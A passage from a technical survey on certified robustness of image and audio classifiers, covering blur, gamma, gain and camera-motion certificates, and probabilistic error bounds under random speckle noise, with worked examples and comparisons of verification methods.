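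Equal radii can also correspond to different disturbances. At σ = 0.0025, the median radius for waveform smoothing was 0.007996 on both datasets, which is 84.0 decibels below the spoken keywords and 91.0 decibels below the environmental sounds. The 7-decibel gap is what one would expect from the clip lengths, one second for the keywords and five seconds for the environmental sounds. A longer clip has a larger norm, so the same radius is a smaller fraction of it. The medians are identical because 10,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 0.007996, or 3.2σ. At least half of the clips in each median had therefore reached this limit, and their true radii could be quite different.

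Processing the input after adding noise also changes what the certificate means. Park and colleagues clipped noisy waveforms to the range from −1 to 1 before classification. On spoken keywords, clipping changed the waveform by 272 times the norm of the added noise, probably because the clean recordings exceeded the range. The share of recordings with a correct label and a nonzero radius fell from 92.25% to 80.05%. The certificate still covered the original waveform ball, but it applied to the clipping step and the classifier together, so it would not apply to the classifier deployed without clipping.

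Park and colleagues regard ordinary images as the simpler case, since developers usually add noise to the normalised pixels. Radar and ultrasound images are closer to audio, because a SAR system, for example, can add noise before or after taking the logarithm. If it adds noise to the intensities, the logarithm and any despeckling filter become part of the certified classifier, and the certified ball consists of changes to the intensities. If it adds noise to the log image, the ball consists of relative changes to them.

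A developer who has only B-mode images can certify a model against changes to the displayed pixels, but not against changes to the raw echoes. On a 60-decibel display of 224 by 224 grey pixels, scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.498 covers a uniform gain change of 0.13 decibels, ignoring pixels that are already black or white. To cover the scanner's settings, the developer would have to add the noise, or apply another random change, before the scanner's processing and include that processing in the certified system.

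## Certificates for blur, gamma correction and camera motion

A gain error has only one parameter, but Gaussian smoothing over the pixels of a log image covered only 0.017 decibels of gain. Blur, gamma correction and camera motion also have few parameters, such as the strength of a blur or the distance a camera moves. A proof over these parameters instead of the pixels can cover disturbances far larger than any certified ℓ2 ball, because it doesn't have to cover all the other changes of the same size.

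### Blur as a straight line through image space

Software blurs an image by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using a grid of weights called the kernel. A camera-shake kernel has equal weights along a short line, and a box-blur kernel has equal weights over a square. A sharpening kernel gives the central pixel a weight above 1 and some neighbours negative weights. The weights in all three kernels add up to 1, so uniform areas keep their brightness.

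In 2024, researchers published a method for verifying networks against these three kernels. They write each kernel as a linear function of its strength t. If t = 0 leaves the image alone and t = 1 applies the full kernel, linearity leaves only one possibility:

K(t) = (1 − t)·K₀ + t·K₁,

where K₀ is the kernel that changes nothing and K₁ is the full kernel. Convolution is linear in the kernel, so the disturbed image is

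x(t) = x + t·v,

where v is the fully blurred image minus the original. As t grows, the image moves along a straight line. The method places one extra linear layer in front of the network, with t as its input, v as its weights and x as its bias. The verifier, a program that tries to prove that the label stays the same, then has one input to consider instead of many thousands.

Suppose a full blur changes the 150,528 values of a colour photograph by a root mean square of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. The ℓ2 norm of v is then 19, which is 39 times the certified radius of 0.498 from the previous section, so that ℓ2 certificate would cover the blur only up to t = 0.026.

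The linear form doesn't model shorter shakes realistically. A five-pixel camera shake at half strength gives the central pixel a weight of 0.6 and the other four 0.1 each, which looks like a sharp image with a faint smear over it. A real shake of half the length would spread the weight evenly over fewer pixels. A certificate for every t from 0 to 1 therefore doesn't necessarily cover every shorter shake, and a developer would have to verify those kernels as well.

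### A three-pixel example

An invented image of three pixels in a row, (0.3, 0.9, 0.3), shows a bright line on a darker background. The full blur averages each pixel with its two neighbours and repeats the outer pixels at the edges. It turns the image into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so v = (0.2, −0.4, 0.2), with norm 0.49.

An equally small network computes the score

s = x₁ − 0.35 + ReLU(x₂ − 0.7)

and gives the correct label when s is positive. On the sharp image s is 0.15. An attacker can bring it to zero by lowering the first two pixels by 0.075 each, a change of norm 0.106. The full blur moves the image more than four times as far.

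The simplest proof gives each pixel its own interval. Over all blur strengths, x₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.9. The lowest score in the box formed by these intervals is −0.05, at x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.5, so the proof fails. A more precise calculation on the same box would also fail, since the model gets that image wrong. But no blur produces that image, because x₁ is 0.3 only when there is no blur, and x₂ is then 0.9.

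Substituting the line x + t·v into the score keeps the two pixels linked:

s(t) = −0.05 + 0.2t + ReLU(0.2 − 0.4t).

The score's true minimum is 0.05, at t = 0.5, so the network is right at every blur strength. A verifier replaces the ReLU unit, whose input changes sign at t = 0.5, with straight lines that bound its output from above and below, and passes these bounds to the next layer. The lower line is commonly either zero or the unit's own input. Using zero gives a lower bound on the score of −0.05 + 0.2t, which is negative at t = 0, and using the input gives 0.15 − 0.2t, which is negative at t = 1, so neither line proves the label for every blur strength.

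Input splitting solves this by dividing the range of t and proving each part separately. From 0 to 0.5 the unit is always on and the score is exactly 0.15 − 0.2t. From 0.5 to 1 it is always off and the score is −0.05 + 0.2t. Both stay at or above 0.05, so two short proofs cover the whole range. A verifier that tunes the slope of the lower line could prove this example without splitting by using a slope of one half, but tuning is seldom enough in a network with thousands of units. Plain intervals also work if the pieces are short enough, and here three equal pieces are enough.

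Splitting is practical only because there are few parameters. Splitting each parameter into three pieces requires three proofs for one parameter and 729 for six. Doing the same for every pixel of an image would require more proofs than any computer could complete.

On several standard benchmarks, the linear method verified robustness where the baseline could give no certificates. The difference comes from the proofs, since failing to certify an image does not show that the network gets it wrong. In the three-pixel example, the same network goes from uncertified to fully certified when the proof uses the line instead of the box.

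The same caution applies to an earlier study of filtering attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which used an interval for each pixel. It found that convolutional networks were more robust than multilayer perceptrons (networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer), and that perceptrons with more units and layers were less robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the error of interval bounds grows with depth, so the deeper perceptrons may appear weaker partly because their bounds are looser.

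### Training a network so that the proof succeeds

A verifier often fails on ordinarily trained networks because its bounds become too loose. Certified training makes the network easier to verify. Its basic form, interval bound propagation, passes a box of possible inputs for each training image through the network, layer by layer, and computes an upper limit on the loss anywhere in the box. Training then lowers this limit instead of the loss on the image itself.

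Because the boxes are loose, the limit can be far above the true worst case, and training against it costs accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes two compromises for norm-bounded attacks. One, called SABR, propagates only a small box, placed where an attack suggests the loss is high. The other, MTL-IBP, mixes the loss under a PGD attack with the interval limit:

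L = (1 − α)·L_PGD + α·L_IBP.

The mixture is adversarial training at α = 0 and pure interval training at α = 1. Neither SABR's loss nor the mixture is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. The final certificate doesn't depend on either loss, because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the full set of changes.

*Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (announced July 2026) applies certified training to blur. It addresses motion blur from a shaking camera, which might cause a failure in a critical application even when the blur is slight. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, adversarial training on pixel changes helped against motion blur only at small perturbation budgets, and such training does not prove robustness for any image.

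Interval training can still be imprecise when there is only one parameter. If the extra blur layer outputs a separate interval for each pixel, the link between the pixels is lost immediately. Merging that layer with the network's first linear layer preserves the link until the first ReLU units, where separate intervals form again. Training on short ranges of t would keep those intervals narrow, for the same reason that splitting helps the verifier.

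### Smoothing over gain, gamma and blur

Bound propagation gets harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this because it only needs to run the network many times, and it can randomize a transformation's parameters as well as an image's pixels. To randomize the parameters, the developer transforms each copy of the image with randomly chosen values and takes the label the network predicts most often.

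The proof carries over directly to transformations that the literature calls resolvable, meaning that applying the transformation twice is the same as applying it once with a combined parameter. Gain is the simplest case, because in a log image a change of 2 decibels followed by one of 3 is a change of 5. Suppose a developer draws the gain of each copy from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 3 decibels, and the sampled lower bound on the probability of the correct label is 99%. The formula for Gaussian smoothing then gives a certified range of 3 × 2.33, or 7.0 decibels in either direction, which is about 400 times what the pixel certificate covered. This certificate holds only for a uniform gain change with no clipping. For gain alone, subtracting the mean of the log image would work better, because it removes the disturbance altogether.

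Cameras and displays use gamma correction to adjust tones by raising every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power γ. This multiplies every value in the log image by γ, so dividing the log image by its mean would remove the exponent, provided no pixel is completely black. Smoothing also works for images with completely black pixels. An exponent of 2 darkens a mid-grey of 0.5 to 0.25, and an exponent of 0.5 brightens it to 0.71. Applying an exponent of 2 to a uniform mid-grey colour image of 150,528 values changes it by a norm of 97, which is 195 times the radius of 0.498.

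When two gamma corrections are applied in a row, their exponents multiply. In 2021, Muravev and Petiushko proposed smoothing over such multiplicative parameters, with exponents drawn from a Rayleigh distribution. Speckle amplitude follows the same distribution, but in their method one draw applies to the whole image.

The certified range follows from the same worst-case reasoning as before. Let p be the lower bound on the probability of the correct label. Correcting the image with an exponent γ below 1 shrinks the exponents of all the copies, so errors would do the most harm among the smallest exponents. If the classifier is right only above some threshold, which a Rayleigh variable exceeds with probability p, the correction lowers that probability to p raised to the power 1/γ². Setting this to one half gives the lower end of the range, and the opposite case gives the upper end:

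√(log₂(1/p)) < γ < √(log₂(1/(1 − p))).

The alternative is to draw the logarithm of the exponent γ from a Gaussian distribution, which gives a range symmetric in log γ. The table compares calculated values for the two distributions, with the Gaussian set to have the same spread of log γ as the Rayleigh.

| Lower bound on the probability of the correct label | Exponents covered, Rayleigh | Exponents covered, Gaussian in log γ |
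|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.39 to 1.82 | 0.44 to 2.27 |
| 99% | 0.12 to 2.58 | 0.22 to 4.45 |
| 99.9% | 0.04 to 3.16 | 0.14 to 7.26 |

The Rayleigh distribution covers more brightening and less darkening, so the better choice depends on which error a developer expects. The comparison assumes the same probability in both columns, but the two distributions produce different copies, and a classifier may be more accurate on one set than the other.

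Transformation-specific smoothing generalises this by fitting the random distribution to the transformation. When Gaussian blurs are applied in succession, their variances add up. A variance can't be negative, so a one-sided distribution is the natural choice for the variance of the smoothing blur. If that distribution is exponential with mean m, blurring the image beforehand by a variance a makes any given total blur at most exp(a/m) times as likely. An error rate of 1% therefore stays below one half as long as exp(a/m) is less than 50, which means a is less than 3.9m. With a mean of one squared pixel, the certificate covers blurs with a standard deviation of up to about two pixels.

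These formulas assume that transformations compose exactly, which is only approximately true for stored images. In an 8-bit image, gamma correction with an exponent of 2 rounds every grey level up to 11 to black, and no later correction can separate them. Blur loses information at the image's edges. Rotation is worse because software must interpolate between pixels each time, so two rotations of 10 degrees leave a softer image than one of 20. A valid proof for rotation must include a bound on the interpolation error.

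### Moving cameras

When a robot moves, nearby objects shift further across its camera's image than distant ones, and hidden surfaces come into view, so no operation on a single photograph reproduces the change exactly. Camera-motion smoothing draws random camera positions and angles, produces the view from each and takes the most frequent label. The certificate then bounds the camera's movement in metres or degrees.

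Its developers tested it in 2022 on MetaRoom, an indoor robotics dataset they built that includes a dense point cloud (a 3D map made of measured points) of the entire room. Certified accuracy was 81.7% for camera movements of up to 0.1 metres towards or away from the object. They also tested it with a camera mounted on a real robotic arm.

The 0.1-metre movement changes the image more when the object is closer. Moving 0.1 metres towards an object one metre away enlarges it by 11%, which moves a point 80 pixels from the centre outwards by about 9 pixels. For an object three metres away, the same movement shifts the point by fewer than 3 pixels. The 81.7% figure therefore applies to that room and those distances, and a robot working closer to its objects would face a harder problem at the same radius.

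The need for the map is a serious practical limit. Later work on the same problem noted that the method takes a lot of computation to sample so many camera positions and requires a dense point cloud of the whole object. A robot could meet that requirement in a building it has already mapped, but a car on an unfamiliar road could not. The proof also assumes that the map is correct. If someone moves a chair after the mapping, the synthetic views no longer match what the camera would see, and the certificate does not cover the difference.

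### Other disturbances and other images

A blur certificate guarantees almost nothing about other kinds of change, because it covers only a line segment in image space, and a segment contains no ball of any size. The three-pixel network is correct at every blur strength up to a distance of 0.49, yet it has an error 0.106 away in another direction. Similarly, certificates for box blur and camera shake don't cover mixtures of the two, because their segments start at the same sharp image and lead in different directions. A verifier can include the mixtures by using two parameters and the image x + t₁v₁ + t₂v₂, which is still linear in those parameters. Applying one kernel after the other introduces a product of the two strengths, which the linear layer can't represent exactly.

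A certificate applies to only one image, so certified accuracy may be quite different on another hospital's scans or another sensor's photographs, even if the perturbation class is the same. Each certificate computed on the new images would still be valid for the network's predictions, including wrong ones.

In 2022, researchers trained networks on several visual domains and measured their robustness on a domain left out of training. Both certified and empirical robustness carried over to the new domain, but the visual similarity of the images predicted poorly how well they did. A later benchmark of certified training also found signs that this training could improve performance on data unlike the training set. These results are some evidence that robustness to one kind of change survives a change of domain, but they don't show whether a certificate for blur holds under speckle, which would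 be doubtful even on the original images.

Certified robustness can also vary widely with the random seed used in training, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training images. When training methods are compared using a single run of each, a lead of a few points may therefore be luck. Each certificate is still valid, because it applies to one finished set of weights. A developer who retrains a certified network, even with the same data and settings, has to certify it again.

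### Why speckle does not fit

Speckle also has parameters, such as the number of looks and the grain size, but they describe its statistics and do not fix the pattern. For one particular pattern s, the images x + t·x(s − 1) form a straight line from no speckle at t = 0 to full strength at t = 1, as for blur, and a verifier could prove the label at every strength. The proof would not apply to the next radar pass, which would have a different pattern.

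A proof that covers all speckle patterns needs about one free value per grain. A 224 by 224 image with grains of three by three pixels has about 5,600 grains, so splitting the range of each value in half once would produce 2^5,600 cases.

Smoothing over the grains helps, but not enough. Suppose a disturbance has m independent Gaussian parameters, each measured in units of its own standard deviation, and the smoothing noise has the same standard deviations. A typical draw then has length √m, while smoothing with 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 3.8. The table gives the ratio between the two.

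| Disturbance | Free values | Typical size divided by the largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform gain | 1 | 0.3 |
| Camera position and direction | 6 | 0.6 |
| Speckle with grains of nine pixels | about 5,600 | 20 |
| Independent speckle in every pixel | 50,176 | 59 |

A typical disturbance fits inside the certified ball only if it has about 14 free values or fewer. Grain lowers the ratio for speckle from 59 to 20, but by this measure the method would work only if the image consisted of no more than about a dozen grains. Log speckle is not Gaussian, but its length also grows with √m.

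The main obstacle is the set of possible speckle patterns itself, which no better verifier could change. Single-look speckle can multiply the echo from a grain by any positive number. Some patterns therefore darken a tank until it disappears into the field, and others make a tank appear on empty ground. No classifier could label every resulting image correctly, because the same image could come from two different scenes. Such patterns are extremely improbable, so a useful guarantee for speckle has to take their probability into account.

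## Guarantees on the probability of error under random noise

The kind of guarantee that suits speckle bounds how often a random draw of it changes the prediction. The simplest way to get one is to count errors. A developer multiplies a clean scene by simulated speckle, runs the network, and repeats this with n independent speckle patterns. If the true error probability is q, the chance of seeing no error at all is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest q that is still plausible after n correct answers:

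q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no errors in 1,000 noise draws, the error probability is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. A bound of one in a million needs about three million draws without an error, which takes 50 minutes at 1,000 images per second. A few errors only loosen the bound, to 0.47% for one error in 1,000 draws and 1.05% for five.

The formula does not depend on the number of pixels or grains. Each draw is one complete noise pattern, with whatever tail and correlation the noise has, so the method still works with the 5,600 grains that made input splitting fail. Randomized smoothing uses a similar confidence bound but converts it into a radius.

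The bound holds only if the noise model is correct and the noise patterns are drawn independently. Pixels within a pattern can be correlated. Overlapping looks from a single radar flight share part of their speckle, so 1,000 of them count as fewer than 1,000 independent draws. Independence also fails if a developer keeps adjusting the network until it passes on the same patterns, so the test needs new patterns after every change.

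Each 95% bound applies to a single scene, so among 1,000 scenes as many as 50 bounds could be false on average. For all 1,000 to hold at once with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3.3 times as many draws per scene. The developer also needs the clean scene, because a measured radar image already contains speckle and multiplying it by simulated speckle would apply speckle twice.

### Linear bounds turned into probabilities

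*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) derives probability bounds from worst-case verification tools. The margin is the network's score for the correct label minus its score for one chosen wrong label. Existing verifiers can find a linear function a·x' + b that stays below the margin for every image x' in a ball around the original. Whenever this function is positive, the margin is too, so the probability that the network scores the correct label above the wrong one is at least the probability that a·x' + b is positive. The latter is easier to calculate because a·x' + b is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant.

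For noise that is independent between pixels, symmetric around zero and never larger than ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(correct label preferred) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖a‖₂²)),

where μ is the value of the linear function at the original image and must be positive. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix C, the bound is Φ(μ/√(aᵀCa)), the same expression as for a flat decision boundary.

Weng and colleagues reported certified radii up to about 75% larger than the worst-case ones when the guarantee had to hold with probability 99.99% instead of always. For an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 units, the radius rose from 0.032 to 0.056. The gain shrank to 34% with four layers and to 11% for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, whose radius stayed at about half a grey level.

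For the two-layer network, weakening the guarantee from a probability of 99.99% to 5% increases the radius only from 0.056 to 0.058. The linear function becomes a looser bound as the ball grows and is soon negative even at the original image, so this looseness limits the method more than the noise does.

Correlated gamma speckle does not meet the conditions of either formula. It is skewed and has no upper limit, and its grain makes the noise dependent between pixels. It also pushes the image outside the ball in which the linear bound holds. It would take more than 2,000 looks to keep all 784 pixels of a mid-grey MNIST-sized image within 0.056 of their true values with probability 99.99%.

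The Gaussian version comes closer, since it allows correlation and the logarithm of heavily averaged speckle is nearly Gaussian. But Gaussian noise has no upper limit either. Weng and colleagues set its standard deviation to at most a third of the radius ε, which keeps each pixel inside the ball 99.7% of the time. If the noise is independent across pixels, all 784 stay inside only 12% of the time, so this does not strictly prove a probability of 99.99%. A strict proof would need a standard deviation of about ε/5.3 or less.

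### The smallest margin in a sample

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, dispensed with the linear bounds and sampled the network directly. They compute the margin on N noisy images and keep the smallest value. If it isn't negative, and

N ≥ (2/q)(ln(1/δ) + 1),

then the probability that the network prefers the chosen wrong label is at most q, with confidence 1 − δ.

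The smallest margin is negative only if at least one draw favoured the wrong label, so this test is equivalent to checking that no draw produced an error. Its formula requires more draws than necessary because the underlying theorem covers a broader class of optimisation problems. For q = 0.1% and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula requires about 25,000 draws, while calculating directly from the zero-error count requires about 11,500.

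The method works with any noise that a computer can sample, including correlated gamma speckle, and the required number of draws does not depend on the size of the network. Anderson and Sojoudi tested it with uniform noise on MNIST networks of up to four layers of 1,024 units. On the largest ReLU network, at q = 0.1%, the worst-case radius was 0.010, while PROVEN gave a radius of 0.013 and sampling gave 0.569. Sampling took nine minutes on a laptop, compared with about one minute for PROVEN.

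Most of this 44-fold difference comes from the loose linear bounds. A second experiment used linear classifiers, for which the linear bound is exact, and sampling certified a radius only about 1.6 times as large as PROVEN's. The remaining difference is about what one would expect from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range of the noise but not its shape.

The MNIST figures are averages over only ten images, with one randomly chosen wrong label for each, so they do not bound the chance that the model predicts one of the other eight wrong labels. Taking the smallest margin over all nine wrong labels would cover these errors without extra draws.

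In *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (2020), Anderson and Sojoudi extended the method to find a region, such as a ball or an ellipsoid, that contains the network's output with high probability. This would suit an ultrasound network that returns a measurement, such as nodule width, instead of a label. The guarantees require a noise distribution that is known or modelled well enough.

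### Sampling inside the network

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) combine sampling with linear bounds in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*. A verifier must estimate the range of inputs that each hidden unit can receive, and the usual estimates are too wide. They run random images from the perturbation region through the network and record the smallest and largest input to each unit. The resulting ranges are narrower, which makes the linear bounds tighter. In a toy network with two inputs and a true minimum output of −33.0, the standard method gave a lower bound of −42 and theirs gave −34.9.

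One paper reports certified radii up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN's, with at least 99% confidence. The noise is drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball, so the guarantee does not apply to speckle. The noise could instead be drawn from a speckle model, but a developer who can do that may as well count the network's output errors on those samples.

One version of the method aims to cover every image in the ball. It widens the sampled ranges by a correction from extreme value theory, which estimates how far the true extreme lies beyond the largest sampled values. Even in the toy network, sampling the output with this correction gave a maximum of 18.83, slightly below the true maximum of 18.89.

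The correction must cover a much larger gap between the sampled maximum and the true maximum when the input has many pixels. For a first-layer unit with equal weights on 784 pixels, the true maximum lies 48 standard deviations above the mean, while the largest of 10,000 random draws typically lies about four above it. The claim to cover the whole ball therefore needs more caution for images than for the toy network.

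### Adding up the probability of boxes

A bound estimated from samples always has some chance of being false. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) avoids this by dividing the space of possible inputs into boxes. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network is right everywhere in it or wrong everywhere in it. The total probability of the boxes where the network is proved right is a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer, and one minus the total probability of the boxes where it is proved wrong is an upper bound. The algorithm then splits the most probable undecided boxes and repeats.

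Suppose a single speckle factor s multiplies the whole image and follows the single-look exponential distribution, and a hypothetical network classifies the image correctly only when s is between 0.1 and 4. The verifier first splits the range of s at 1, 2 and 4. It proves that the network is correct from 1 to 4 and wrong above 4, but cannot yet decide the range below 1. The probability of a correct answer is therefore between 35% and 98%. Four more splits near zero narrow this to between 86% and 92%, and the true value is 88.6%.

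The method needs a formula for the probability of a box, which exists for independent gamma noise but generally not for correlated gamma noise. Boetius and colleagues handle correlated Gaussian noise by adding a linear layer before the network to turn independent Gaussian variables into correlated ones. The same idea should work for speckle, because its intensity is the sum of the squares of two Gaussian variables, the real and imaginary parts of the field. The added layers would correlate the variables and then square them.

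The main barrier is the number of inputs. Boetius and colleagues tested problems with one to eight inputs, and the eight-input problem exceeded the one-hour time limit. Single-look speckle with 5,600 grains would need about 11,200 Gaussian inputs. The method is better suited to disturbances with a few random parameters, such as an uncertain gain combined with a small blur.

It can also be slow to give a precise answer. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, it bounded the rate of unsafe outputs between 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. The exact rate was 1.43%.

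| Method | Noise it admits | Correlated gamma speckle? | Largest problems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVEN (Weng and colleagues) | independent, bounded and symmetric, or Gaussian | no | five layers of 2,048 units, CIFAR-10 |
| Smallest sampled margin (Anderson and Sojoudi) | anything that can be sampled | yes | four layers of 1,024 units, MNIST |
| Sampled ranges (Marzari and colleagues) | uniform in an ℓ∞ ball | no | MNIST and CIFAR networks, verification competition problems |
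| Branch and bound (Boetius and colleagues) | box probabilities with a formula, or correlated Gaussian | in principle, with extra layers | 10,000 units with four inputs; seven inputs within an hour |

### Very rare errors and images outside the sample

When errors are very rare, counting them takes a lot of computation. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) combine two estimates that take less in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. One fits a normal distribution to the sampled margins and calculates the error probability from its tail. This needs few draws but can be inaccurate for rare events. For example, suppose the score is the sum of 400 equal grains of single-look speckle, and errors occur when the sum is too bright. If the normal fit gives an error probability of one in a million, the true probability is almost five times higher.

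The other estimate uses adaptive multi-level splitting, which keeps the noisy images closest to causing an error, makes randomly altered copies of them, and repeats until some copies cause errors. If a tenth of the images survive each round, six rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The result is an estimate, not a strict upper bound, and the search could miss errors far from the images it keeps.

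Li and colleagues also extend the guarantee from one image to a distribution of images. They draw images from a generator, estimate the error probability for each, and report the share of images with an error probability below a chosen threshold. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 independent images. Without this second level of sampling, a guarantee covers only the images that the developer tested, so testing a million speckle patterns on scans from five patients gives no bound for a sixth patient.

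The generator also has to produce images similar to those the network will process in use. A radar simulator that always shows vehicles on open grass would provide no guarantee for vehicles in a town.

### A wrong noise model

The earlier linear classifier with 10,000 pixels had an error rate of 0.003% under four-look speckle that was independent between pixels. A developer who tests it on 10,000 such patterns has about a three in four chance of seeing no errors, and would then bound the error probability at 0.03%. If the real radar produces speckle grains of 25 pixels, the true error rate is 21%, or 700 times the bound, because the bound is valid only for the independent speckle used in the test.

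If a network's error probability is at most q under the noise model, and the probability of any event differs by at most η between the model and the real noise, then the true error probability is at most q + η. But small errors in the noise model add up over many speckle grains. With 5,600 independent grains, assuming 4.4 looks when the true number is 4 already pushes η above 0.9. The bound is then useless, even though the network might behave almost identically under both noise distributions.

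A more practical precaution is to repeat the test over a plausible range for the number of looks and the grain size, and report the worst result. Simulated speckle can still differ from measured speckle in ways that no setting reproduces, so some of the noise samples should come from repeated measurements of an unchanged scene.

### An adversary who chooses the noise

A bound on the probability of error under random noise gives some protection against an attacker who can only try random patterns. If the error probability is one in a million, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is at most 0.05%.

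A guarantee on the probability of error under random noise does not cover an attacker who can choose the noise pattern. With independent speckle at 100 looks, the linear classifier's error probability is below 10⁻⁸⁰. An attacker can still reach the decision boundary by darkening each mid-grey pixel by 0.01, a fifth of the speckle's standard deviation.

This is a reason to want a worst-case guarantee as well, but no useful classifier could have one over all possible speckle. With independent speckle, the pattern s = y/x turns any image x into any other image y, as long as neither has completely black pixels. A classifier that kept its label under every pattern would have to give all these images the same label. Anderson and Sojoudi argue more mildly that, for random inputs in general, requiring a correct answer for every possible input is often too strict.

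When speckle is strong, a worst-case guarantee is still of little use even if it excludes the least likely patterns. For 5,600 independent grains, limits that contain 99.9% of single-look patterns must let each grain vary from almost zero to 16 times its true brightness. An adversary could draw almost any picture within those limits. At 100 looks, the limits are 0.56 and 1.61 times the true brightness, which still allows false structures.

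The objection holds unless an extreme number of looks are averaged. At 10,000 looks, far more than is practical, the limits are about ±5%. On a mid-grey image, that is a change of seven grey levels, so an ordinary ℓ∞ certificate for eight grey levels would cover at least 99.9% of the speckle patterns.
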